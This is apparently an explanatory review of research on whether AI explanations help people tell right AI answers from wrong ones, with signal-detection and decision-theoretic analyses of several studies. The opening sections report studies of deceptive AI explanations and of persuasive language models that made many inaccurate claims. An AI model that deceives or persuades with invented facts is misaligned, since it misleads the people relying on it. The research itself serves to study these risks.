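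Answer keys can also be wrong. The study's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), includes a separate set of trivia statements and lists as true the statement that the black box in a plane is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation said, so anyone who believed that explanation would have counted as deceived. The mistake does not affect the results for headlines.

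Participants did pay some attention to the reasoning. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when their statements would not have supported the label even if true.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Landes and colleagues tested whether people who follow AI advice weigh its reasons or defer to it. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

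In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. The advice shifted their answers equally whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

In the second, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. The researchers had set it up to give half of them useless advice, such as daily interpretive dance for one person with idle teammates. Participants rated the useless version far lower than the good one, yet its later advice on the dilemma shifted their answers about as much.

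People judging the reasons for themselves could explain these results, since a good reason is still good when it comes from a bad adviser. The third experiment tested this with 663 people, all of whom received a recommendation to choose the selfish option. Some also read sensible reasons, some read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Sensible reasons did not move them significantly further, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and check it only for obvious faults.

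This is plausible, but reasons may instead have had a small effect that the study was not large enough to confirm, since the reported averages imply a shift of nearly 10 points with sensible reasons. The sensible reasons were also rather obvious, such as that an extra $100 would be useful, and a bare recommendation may have prompted people to think of them on their own. A fairer test would use reasons that participants could not easily supply.

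### The case for optimism

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, regards Hackenburg and colleagues' results as good news. The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence, while the psychological techniques and personal tailoring added little or nothing. Stafford argues that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that it speaks well of their listeners that this works. He adds that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably also hear the other side. If models start pushing lies, he expects people to learn not to trust them, since books full of lies have existed for a very long time without destroying human reason.

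Some evidence supports this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had an advantage over false ones in conversations, but not when participants received only a bare hint. One would expect this if arguments for true claims tend to be better and people can partly tell. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth when models arguing about conspiracy theories were free to lie, but telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. In the Bayes calculation, this restriction lowers the probability of a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

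Stafford's argument is weakest where it infers that people weigh facts because facts persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts persuasion as rational only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, roughly ten of them inaccurate. Nobody can scrutinise that many claims in a short chat, so the number of claims may itself have worked as a cue.

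Making things up did not increase persuasion, which Stafford finds reassuring, but it did not significantly reduce it either. Listeners who were weighing the facts should have found the invented ones less convincing. Stafford concedes that choosing claims for their effect, whether or not they are true, sounds like the formal definition of bullshit, and expects trust to decline in the long run. That may happen, but participants in Landes and colleagues' study kept following an adviser they had just rated as poor.

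People seem to respond to what looks like evidence. This is better than responding to flattery, and it serves them well as long as most of what looks like evidence is true.

### A lucky argument, an honest mistake and a trusted expert

Persuasion meets Stafford's standard if it works through evidence and argument, and it passes the Bayes test if it would have been less likely had the answer been wrong. Some awkward cases satisfy only one of the two.

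Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that the increase is invalid because the law forbids rent rises in winter. There is no such law, but the increase is invalid for another reason. The tenant relied on an apparent fact and reached the right answer, so neither the reasoning nor the result looks bad. The Bayes test reveals the problem, because a chatbot that invents laws could just as easily have invented one that favoured the landlord. A study that asked only about this rent increase would count the explanation as a success. Researchers would need to include questions that the chatbot gets wrong to detect the fault.

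Suppose an AI tells a patient that a drug is safe and accurately summarises every trial so far. The patient checks the summary and takes the drug, but years later a much larger trial finds a rare but serious harm. The patient's belief was false, but it was well formed by both standards, because safe drugs do well in trials more often than dangerous ones. Another patient who refused the drug on a hunch would have been right only by luck. Researchers should therefore score the explanation against the best verdict available at the time, not against information that nobody had.

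Finally, suppose a housing lawyer reads the lease and says only "Don't pay". The tenant had thought the chances were even, but knows that this lawyer is right about such clauses 95 per cent of the time, and so becomes 95 per cent sure. By Stafford's standard, there is little to recommend this change of mind unless the lawyer's record counts as evidence. By the Bayes test, the lawyer's answer is an excellent reason to change one's mind, and a far better one than the chatbot's convincing explanations, which could justify only 76 per cent confidence.

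Landes and colleagues cite philosophers who think that relying on someone else's moral verdict stunts a person's own understanding, even if the verdict is correct. That is a good reason to want explanations as well as answers to moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise to an uncle. It is a much weaker reason when a tenant wants to know what a rent clause means. A chatbot could in principle earn the same trust as a lawyer on that question, if it was right about leases often enough for the tenant to know it was reliable.

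## Measures that depend on whether the AI is right

Researchers can estimate rates like the two in the Bayes calculation by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and counting how many of each they accept. A conditional measure is a score computed separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Let *H* (for "hits") be the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and *F* (for "false alarms") the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Both terms come from research on how people detect faint signals. For a perfect judge, *H* is 100 per cent and *F* is 0. Both are 100 per cent for someone who accepts everything, and about 50 per cent for someone who tosses a coin. The simplest measure of discrimination is the gap *H* − *F*, which is zero in these last two cases because whether the person accepts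 an answer doesn't depend on whether it is right.

If the AI is right with probability *p*, the share of correct judgements is:

Accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

When the AI is right half the time, this simplifies to ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2, so accuracy and the gap rank people in the same order. At any other value of *p*, the two rankings can differ. For example, someone who always follows a mostly accurate AI has high accuracy but a gap of zero.

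Palod and colleagues' experiment is convenient for comparing measures because the AI was right half the time. One group saw only the AI's answer. Other groups also read one-sided justifications, full reasoning traces, summaries of the traces, or two-sided explanations, which gave arguments for and against the answer. The researchers modelled the two-sided explanations on peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's merits against its faults.

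### Separating discrimination from bias

The gap can shrink or grow when people become more willing to accept answers in general, even if their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed. Signal-detection theory provides separate measures of this willingness and this ability.

Suppose each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and the reader accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure *d*′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, then:

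*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Acceptance bias = [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A positive bias means the person tends to accept answers. Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call the result the criterion.

For the group that read full traces, *H* was 75 per cent and *F* was 54 per cent. Since *z*(75%) is 0.67 and *z*(54%) is 0.10, *d*′ is 0.57 and the bias is 0.39.

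For example, a reader with a *d*′ of 0.5 and no bias accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If the same reader lowers their threshold for accepting answers, they might accept 89 per cent of right answers and 77 per cent of wrong ones. The gap falls from 20 points to 12, but *d*′ is still 0.5 because the reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

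The first two columns below come from Palod and colleagues, and the rest follow from them.

| What people saw | *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* | *d*′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
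| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

None of these groups was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. An unbiased reader with a *d*′ of 0.57 would accept 61 per cent of right answers and 39 per cent of wrong ones. With a *d*′ of 0.16, the reader would accept 53 and 47 per cent, barely better than guessing.

These values pool the judgements of everyone in a group, because each participant judged only four right and four wrong answers, too few to calculate a *d*′ for each person. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to make *d*′ a little too low.

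### Did only two-sided explanations help?

In Palod and colleagues' table, all four kinds of explanation had a higher *d*′ than the answer alone, and full traces had the highest. These results do not support their conclusion that two-sided explanations were the only kind that "genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect AI outputs".

The two-sided, summary and full-trace groups all accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the full-trace group did so very narrowly. The paper incorrectly says that only the two-sided group did both. One-sided justifications were the only kind of explanation that raised *F*.

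One other score in the paper, *F*₀.₅, seems to favour two-sided explanations. It is unrelated to *F* above, and combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that people accepted, giving more weight to the first. The paper lists 0.606 for two-sided explanations and 0.589 for full traces. But the two shares it reports for full traces (57.9 and 76.0 per cent) give 0.608 under its own formula, so this advantage appears to be an arithmetical error.

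People who read two-sided explanations had about the same acceptance bias as people who saw no explanation, whereas one-sided justifications and full traces made people noticeably more ready to accept an answer. The lower bias is useful if accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, but it is a different advantage from better discrimination between right and wrong answers.

All of these differences are within sampling error. With about a hundred right and a hundred wrong answers per group, each *d*′ has a standard error of roughly 0.18. Two groups would need to differ by about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest difference here is 0.41. The four explanation groups combined have a gap of 18 points, compared with 6 for the answer-only group, but that difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Explanations may have helped people discriminate, but the experiment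 is too small to establish that they did, let alone which kind was best.

The same caution applies when Palod and colleagues divide the judgements by how well people thought they knew the problem. When people said they could not solve it, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the AI's answer alone, 56.7 per cent with two-sided explanations and 58.9 per cent with full traces. When people said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was highest with the AI's answer alone, at 80.0 per cent, and lowest with two-sided explanations, at 61.5 per cent. Arguments on both sides may have unsettled people who should have trusted their own solution, but very few judgements fell into this last category.

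### False trust and the AI's accuracy

Palod and colleagues base much of their case on "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = *F*(1 − *p*) / [*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*)]

False trust is the probability, given by Bayes' rule, that an answer is wrong once the reader has accepted it. It is the risk that matters to a tenant who has accepted a chatbot's answer and is about to act on it. But it can be a badly misleading measure of the tenant's skill or of an explanation's quality, because it depends on how often the AI is right.

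The table below keeps *H* and *F* fixed at the values for two of the groups and changes only the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | False trust, answer only | False trust, full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 63% |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 47% | 42% |
| 70% | 28% | 24% |
| 90% | 9% | 7% |

Readers' skill is the same throughout each column, yet their false trust falls by more than 55 points as the AI improves. If a researcher tested full traces with an AI that was right half the time, and bare answers with one that was right 90 per cent of the time, false trust would be 42 per cent with the traces and 9 per cent with the bare answers. The traces would look much worse, even though the people who read them were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

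In practice *H* and *F* would probably change too, since people who know that an AI is usually right tend to accept more of its answers. This makes comparisons between studies even harder. False trust is a fair way to compare explanations only when the groups see equally accurate answers, as they did in this experiment.

Extreme caution can also produce a low figure. Someone who accepts only one answer out of a hundred has false trust of zero if that answer is correct, even though they rejected every other correct answer. Palod and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also report acceptance of right and wrong answers.

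Their results on false trust are also more favourable to explanations than their summary suggests. The answer-only group had the highest false trust, at 47.3 per cent, while the four explanation groups ranged from 40.9 to 43.9 per cent. Yet they write that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They attribute the answer-only figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. This does not explain the difference, because they assigned people to the groups at random and limited knowledge should have affected all five.

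### Switching and holding firm

*H* and *F* count every acceptance equally, including those where the person already agreed with the AI. To isolate the AI's influence, researchers can ask for a judgement before and after people see its answer. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-Based Advice?*, proposed two ratios for this design:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

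Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps their right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose 100 tenants each decide whether their own lease allows a rent increase, then see a chatbot's answer and decide again. The chatbot is right about 70 leases and wrong about 30.

Of the 70 tenants who receive a right answer, 40 were wrong at first, and 30 of these switch. Relative AI reliance is therefore 30/40, or 75 per cent. Of the 30 tenants who receive a wrong answer, 12 were right at first, and nine of these keep their answer, so relative self-reliance is 9/12, also 75 per cent. If everyone who already agreed with the chatbot keeps their answer, *H* is 60/70, or 86 per cent, and *F* is 21/30, or 70 per cent.

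Of the 21 tenants who ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, 18 had already reached it on their own, and only three gave up a correct answer because of the chatbot. An *F* of 70 per cent therefore overstates how gullible these tenants were.

Neither ratio reflects improvements in those same 18 cases. An explanation that quoted the sentence about the twelve months might lead some of these tenants to notice a mistake they shared with the chatbot, which is exactly the kind of help an explanation should give. The denominators can also be very small, as with the 12 tenants here. Finally, the ratios do not measure how much an explanation adds to what a person already knows, which requires the value-of-information measures discussed below.

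### Lay people and skin cancer

An experiment on skin disease shows how much an average can hide. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each person first read a short guide to the warning signs, then judged 12 images with and without help from an image classifier. They chose the images so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

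One group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heatmap of the important regions, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. GPT-4V received the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and had to justify it from the photograph by going through the standard warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and skipping any without visual evidence. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves as one reason for the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues describe such explanations as wrong but plausible to people without medical training, and note that the cited features were often only partly present or hard to see.

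The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging alone.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest gain when the AI was right, the largest loss when it was wrong, and the largest improvement overall. The final version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, has the same main figures for lay people, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

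### The break-even point

Whether the written explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when it was right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong. The two effects cancel when:

4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*)

*p* = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58

The explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, and lower it if the AI is right less often. This assumes that the gains and losses per image don't change with the AI's accuracy.

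Compared with no AI at all, AI help with a written explanation breaks even when the AI is right about 61 per cent of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)). If the AI is right between 58 and 61 per cent of the time, people would do better with the explanation than with the bare prediction, but best on their own.

These thresholds are rough. Chance could easily explain both the extra gain from explanations when the AI was right (*p* = 0.18) and the extra loss when it was wrong (*p* = 0.11). The evidence that explanations widened the difference between the two cases is stronger (*p* = 0.03). After adjusting for participants' age, experience and other characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated the gain at 5.1 points and the loss at 6.2, which would put the break-even point at 55 per cent.

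The AI that people actually use may be less accurate than the one in the experiment. In October 2026 a dermatologist tested two leading language models on 200 lesions, each with six possible diagnoses. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each chose the right diagnosis about 42 per cent of the time, while an image classifier with a 2015 design did so 62 per cent of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the break-even point, because choosing among six diagnoses is harder than choosing between two, and doctors had found all of these lesions worrying enough to biopsy. But someone who sends a chatbot a photograph of a mole usually gets both the diagnosis and the explanation from the same language model, without the specialised classifier that made the explanations worthwhile in the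 experiment.

### How an average gain hides missed errors

If the AI got 1,000 images right and 200 wrong, the same proportions as in the experiment, people shown written explanations would make 48 more correct judgements on the first group and 13 fewer on the second than people shown the prediction alone. The net gain is 35 correct judgements, or 2.9 percentage points. A researcher who reported only this average would conclude that explanations helped, even though people had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. As AI becomes more accurate, these losses affect the average less, which makes the problem harder to see.

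Because participants chose between two diagnoses, accuracy when the AI was right is the same as *H*, and accuracy when it was wrong is 1 − *F*. Written explanations therefore raised *H* by 4.8 points and *F* by 6.5, so the gap between them shrank slightly. These results show no sign that the explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, which raised overall accuracy because the AI was usually right.

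Participants averaged 69.7 per cent accuracy alone and 75.8 per cent with the AI's help, but they would have scored 83.3 per cent by accepting every prediction. They could therefore have raised their average accuracy just by deferring to the AI, as people could with any AI that is more accurate than they are.

Another result suggests deference. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, poor written explanations still improved lay people's accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than poor heatmaps or poorly matched images did. If people had been weighing the content, one would expect poor explanations to help much less. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people improved overall because they relied more on the model, and that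 the team had simply been able to train a very good one.

### Why physicians looked resistant

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with help from an AI that was right about 79 per cent of the time. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5 per cent of cases.

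The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7. Physicians therefore did best without an explanation, the opposite of the result for lay people, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article on the published study, attributes this to expertise, which it calls a "firewall".

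The physicians' accuracy is weak evidence that expertise protects them, though it may well do so. If a physician is right only about one time in nine, a wrong prediction can turn very few correct diagnoses into incorrect ones. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one has deferred to it completely, yet their accuracy stays the same. The lay participants' accuracy could fall much further, because they started at nearly 70 per cent and had only two options. To test for resistance, one would need to know how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis (*F*), or how often those who were right at first kept their diagnosis (relative self-reliance).

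Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task avoids the difference in difficulty. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment, deferential participants were about 7 percentage points less common among physicians than among students. But the definition also counts people who would have got the cases with wrong predictions wrong without any AI. Each participant saw only two or three such cases, so many may have met the definition because they did not know the answers. This also affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's predictions, because weaker participants were more likely to meet the definition.

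The order of information may also matter. According to Columbia DBMI's account of the published version, physicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. But in the preprint, the increase with written explanations was 19 points before adjustment and about 12 points after, and the adjusted increase was not statistically significant.

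Physicians who received written explanations seemed better able to judge their own reliability, because their confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without AI. But among lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Explanations may help specialists more than general physicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7 per cent balanced accuracy with explanations and 79.9 per cent with the AI's prediction alone. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas that people catch and the share of harmless lesions that they clear, so the more common diagnosis does not dominate the score. It does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists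 could have become worse at detecting the AI's errors even though their average rose.

### When some mistakes cost more

The measures so far count every mistake equally, but telling someone that a melanoma is harmless is far worse than sending them to a doctor about an ordinary mole.

Suppose that a mistake made when the AI is wrong costs *k* times as much as one made when it is right. This might happen if most of the AI's errors were missed melanomas, while its right answers mainly spared people a needless appointment. For lay people, written explanations would then be better than the bare prediction only if:

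4.8*p* > 6.5*k*(1 − *p*)

An explanation that improves accuracy can still do more harm than good if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. When the AI is right about ten images in twelve, the explanations are worth showing as long as the more serious mistake is less than about 3.7 times as bad as the other. If it is ten times as bad, the AI must be right about 93 per cent of the time before they are worth showing.

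The lay people's results for each diagnosis show that this concern is real. Across all kinds of help, AI raised their accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the average gain came from recognising harmless moles. This saves worry and appointments, but most patients would presumably care more about catching the cancers.

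The better of two explanations can also depend on which kind of mistake is worse, even when both produce the same accuracy. In the exam experiment, people judged correctly 60.4 per cent of the time with either full traces or two-sided explanations. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who read full traces would reject 25 right ones and accept 54 wrong ones, while people who read two-sided explanations would reject about 32 and accept about 47, for a total of 79 mistakes in each case. The two-sided explanations are better if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, and the traces are better if rejecting a right one is.

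This balance also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, two-sided explanations would lead them to reject about 13 more right answers in every 200 and accept one or two fewer wrong ones. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

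## What an explanation adds to what the person already knows

Acceptance rates measure how well people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but not whether an explanation gave them any new information. A tenant who has already noticed the sentence about the twelve months learns nothing from a chatbot that quotes it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation first by how much it could improve a particular decision, given what people already know, and then by how much it actually improves that decision.

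### What a piece of information is worth

Their framework comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A decision problem has a state *s* that the person does not know, such as whether the lease allows the increase. Each state has a prior probability. The person chooses from a set of possible actions *a*, such as paying or disputing, and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*) scores each action in each state. A signal is anything the person observes before choosing.

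To value a signal *V*, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state. When this agent sees a particular signal *v*, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is:

*R*(*V*) = Σ *p*(*v*) × max over *a* of [Σ *p*(*s* | *v*) *u*(*a*, *s*)]

With no signal, the ideal agent picks the single action with the best average score, *R*(∅). The value of the signal is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). Nobody who has only that signal can beat the ideal agent on average, so *R*(*V*) is also the highest average score people could achieve with it.

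Suppose half of all clauses like the tenant's allow a mid-term increase, and the tenant reads such clauses correctly 70 per cent of the time. One chatbot's explanation paraphrases the words the tenant relied on and always points to the tenant's conclusion. Another chatbot's explanation reports how similar disputes ended. It also points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the tenant's. Someone who had not read the lease would learn as much from one explanation as from the other.

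Now suppose the tenant has to state a probability that the increase is allowed, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if allowed, 0 if not). This is the squared error. With no information, the best answer is 50 per cent, which gives an error of 0.25. With only their own reading, the tenant should say 70 or 30 per cent, and the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Adding the paraphrase leaves the expected error at 0.21.

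The report of past disputes agrees with the tenant's reading 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the tenant should then be 0.49/0.58, or about 84 per cent, sure. In the other 42 per cent of cases the two signals cancel out and the tenant should go back to 50 per cent. The expected error falls to:

0.58 × 0.131 + 0.42 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of improvement the marginal value of the AI's information, *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*), where *H* is what the person knows and *A* is what the AI provides. An AI can become more accurate without becoming more useful to an expert if it improves only at things the expert already knows. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) finds that when the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to guess too high where the person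 guesses too low, the person can follow strategies that are guaranteed to improve their decisions on average.

A redundant explanation can also do harm if the tenant mistakes the paraphrase for a second opinion. The tenant would then be 84 per cent sure when the evidence justifies only 70 per cent, and the expected squared error would rise from 0.21 to 0.23. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

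### Why the decision at stake matters

If the tenant only has to answer yes or no, even the independent explanation does not improve accuracy. When it agrees with the tenant's reading, the tenant gives the same answer as before. When it disagrees, both answers are equally likely to be right, so the tenant can only guess. Accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 70 per cent, the same as without an explanation. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that neither chatbot had helped.

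But suppose that disputing the increase saves the tenant £500 if it is invalid and costs £2,000 in fees if it is valid. A dispute is worthwhile only if the tenant is more than 80 per cent sure that the increase is invalid, and the tenant's own reading is never enough to make them that sure. If the past disputes also suggest that the increase is invalid, the tenant is 84 per cent sure and should go ahead. This happens to 29 tenants in every 100, of whom on average about 24.5 win and 4.5 lose. The average gain across all 100 tenants is £32.50 each.

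| What the tenant uses | Expected squared error | Yes-or-no accuracy | Average gain from disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reading | 0.21 | 70% | £0 |
| Own reading and paraphrase | 0.21 | 70% | £0 |
| The same, but mistaking the paraphrase for a second opinion | 0.23 | 70% | −£125 |
| Own reading and past disputes | 0.18 | 70% | £32.50 |

Researchers often don't know exactly what is at stake for the people who will read an explanation. For choices like the tenant's, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's value at every threshold, meaning the probability at which someone would switch from one action to the other. If one explanation is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision about that question. They also suggest reporting the lowest of these values. This seems too cautious, because the past disputes would score zero.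 They don't help someone whose threshold is 50 or 90 per cent, but they are valuable to a tenant whose threshold is 80.

### Three values of an explanation

Let *X* be all the information about a case, including anything only the person can see. Let *Z* be the explanation, and *A* the decisions people make without it. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

Theoretic value = *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅)

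Human-complementary value = *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*)

Behavioural value = *B*(with explanation) − *B*(without)

The theoretic value of an explanation is the most an ideal agent could gain by using the details of each case. It is the same for every explanation, which Guo and colleagues regard as an advantage because researchers can calculate it before they design one. If even an ideal agent would gain little from these details, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

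For the human-complementary value, the ideal agent sees people's decisions instead of the case. *R*(*A*) is the best score anyone could get by knowing only what people decided, and *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) is what people have missed. The explanation itself can supply *R*(*A*, *Z*) − *R*(*A*) of this. The rest has to come from details of the case that the explanation might prompt people to use better. In the tenant's case, measured by squared error, each chatbot's explanation is worth 0.04 to someone who has not read the lease. To the tenant, the past disputes are worth 0.03 and the paraphrase is worth nothing.

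However, a decision records only part of what someone knows. A tenant who is 51 per cent sure and one who is 99 per cent sure may both pay, so *R*(*A*) can understate their knowledge. An explanation that only repeated the confident tenant's reasons might then appear to add information. Asking people for probabilities as well as decisions would reduce this problem.

Researchers measure the behavioural value experimentally, as people's average score, *B*, with the explanation minus their average score without it. It can be negative, which is impossible for the ideal agent, who can ignore a useless signal. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation score worse than they would by always taking the same sensible action. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a badly designed task, since just telling people how common each state is would have helped.

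A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy illustrates the first two values. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while doing nothing scores 0.5. In a set of hospital records, the decisions treated as the doctors' came from a program that applied rules to radiology reports. The theoretic and human-complementary values both came to about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information, so these decisions seem to have captured almost none of the useful information. Because a program produced them, the result is very little evidence about doctors.

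*R*(*X*) is hard to estimate for text and images. Nearly every case is unique, so an agent that had memorised the data would score perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the groups work on new data. The grouping discards details that participants could otherwise see, so *R*(*X*) is guaranteed to be a ceiling only if they see the same simplified cases.

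### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns explanations that a system computes only from the inputs and its own prediction, *Ŷ*. Such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s for comparing sources of information. The idea is that once the agent knows the inputs and the prediction, only one explanation is possible, and it would be the same whichever state was true, so seeing it cannot change the agent's probabilities. By the same reasoning, if *X* includes everything the model used, the prediction adds no information either.

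Explanations of this kind could still help a real tenant, who can have the whole lease in hand and miss the second sentence of the clause. The ideal agent would never overlook it, because it knows how every detail of every lease bears on the answer. Anyone who expects these explanations to help is assuming that people don't get everything they could from the information in front of them, which is surely true.

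Guo and colleagues describe a few ways people might fall short. Some understand the case only roughly, like a tenant who skims the lease, and an explanation can save them the effort of working out what they missed. Others have sensible beliefs but act on them inconsistently. An explanation may help them judge when the AI is likely to be right, so that they can follow it in those cases. Someone who knows nothing about leases or the chatbot's record has no basis for assessing the reasons, so the explanation would have to contain something directly useful, such as the probability that the answer is right.

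The proposition does not cover explanations that add new facts about the case. If the chatbot finds a court ruling against this landlord, its explanation no longer depends only on the lease and the answer, so even an ideal agent could learn from it. The same is true if the explanation draws on documents the person has not read. The proposition therefore fits highlights and feature scores better than it fits a chatbot that can search the web.

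### Fake reviews, sentiment and a model audit

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive in Lai and Tan's experiment, and whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. An AI made predictions in both. The table gives the behavioural value of each explanation in percentage points of accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the hotel reviews.

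| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Randomly highlighted words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People are poor at spotting fake reviews. Their unaided decisions captured at most about a fifth of the information available to an ideal agent. The real highlights and the similar reviews could each have supplied between a quarter and two fifths of what people had missed. For the sentiment tasks, nearly all the explanations had a value close to zero once the ideal agent knew people's decisions. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers could have predicted the disappointing results with the framework before running the study.

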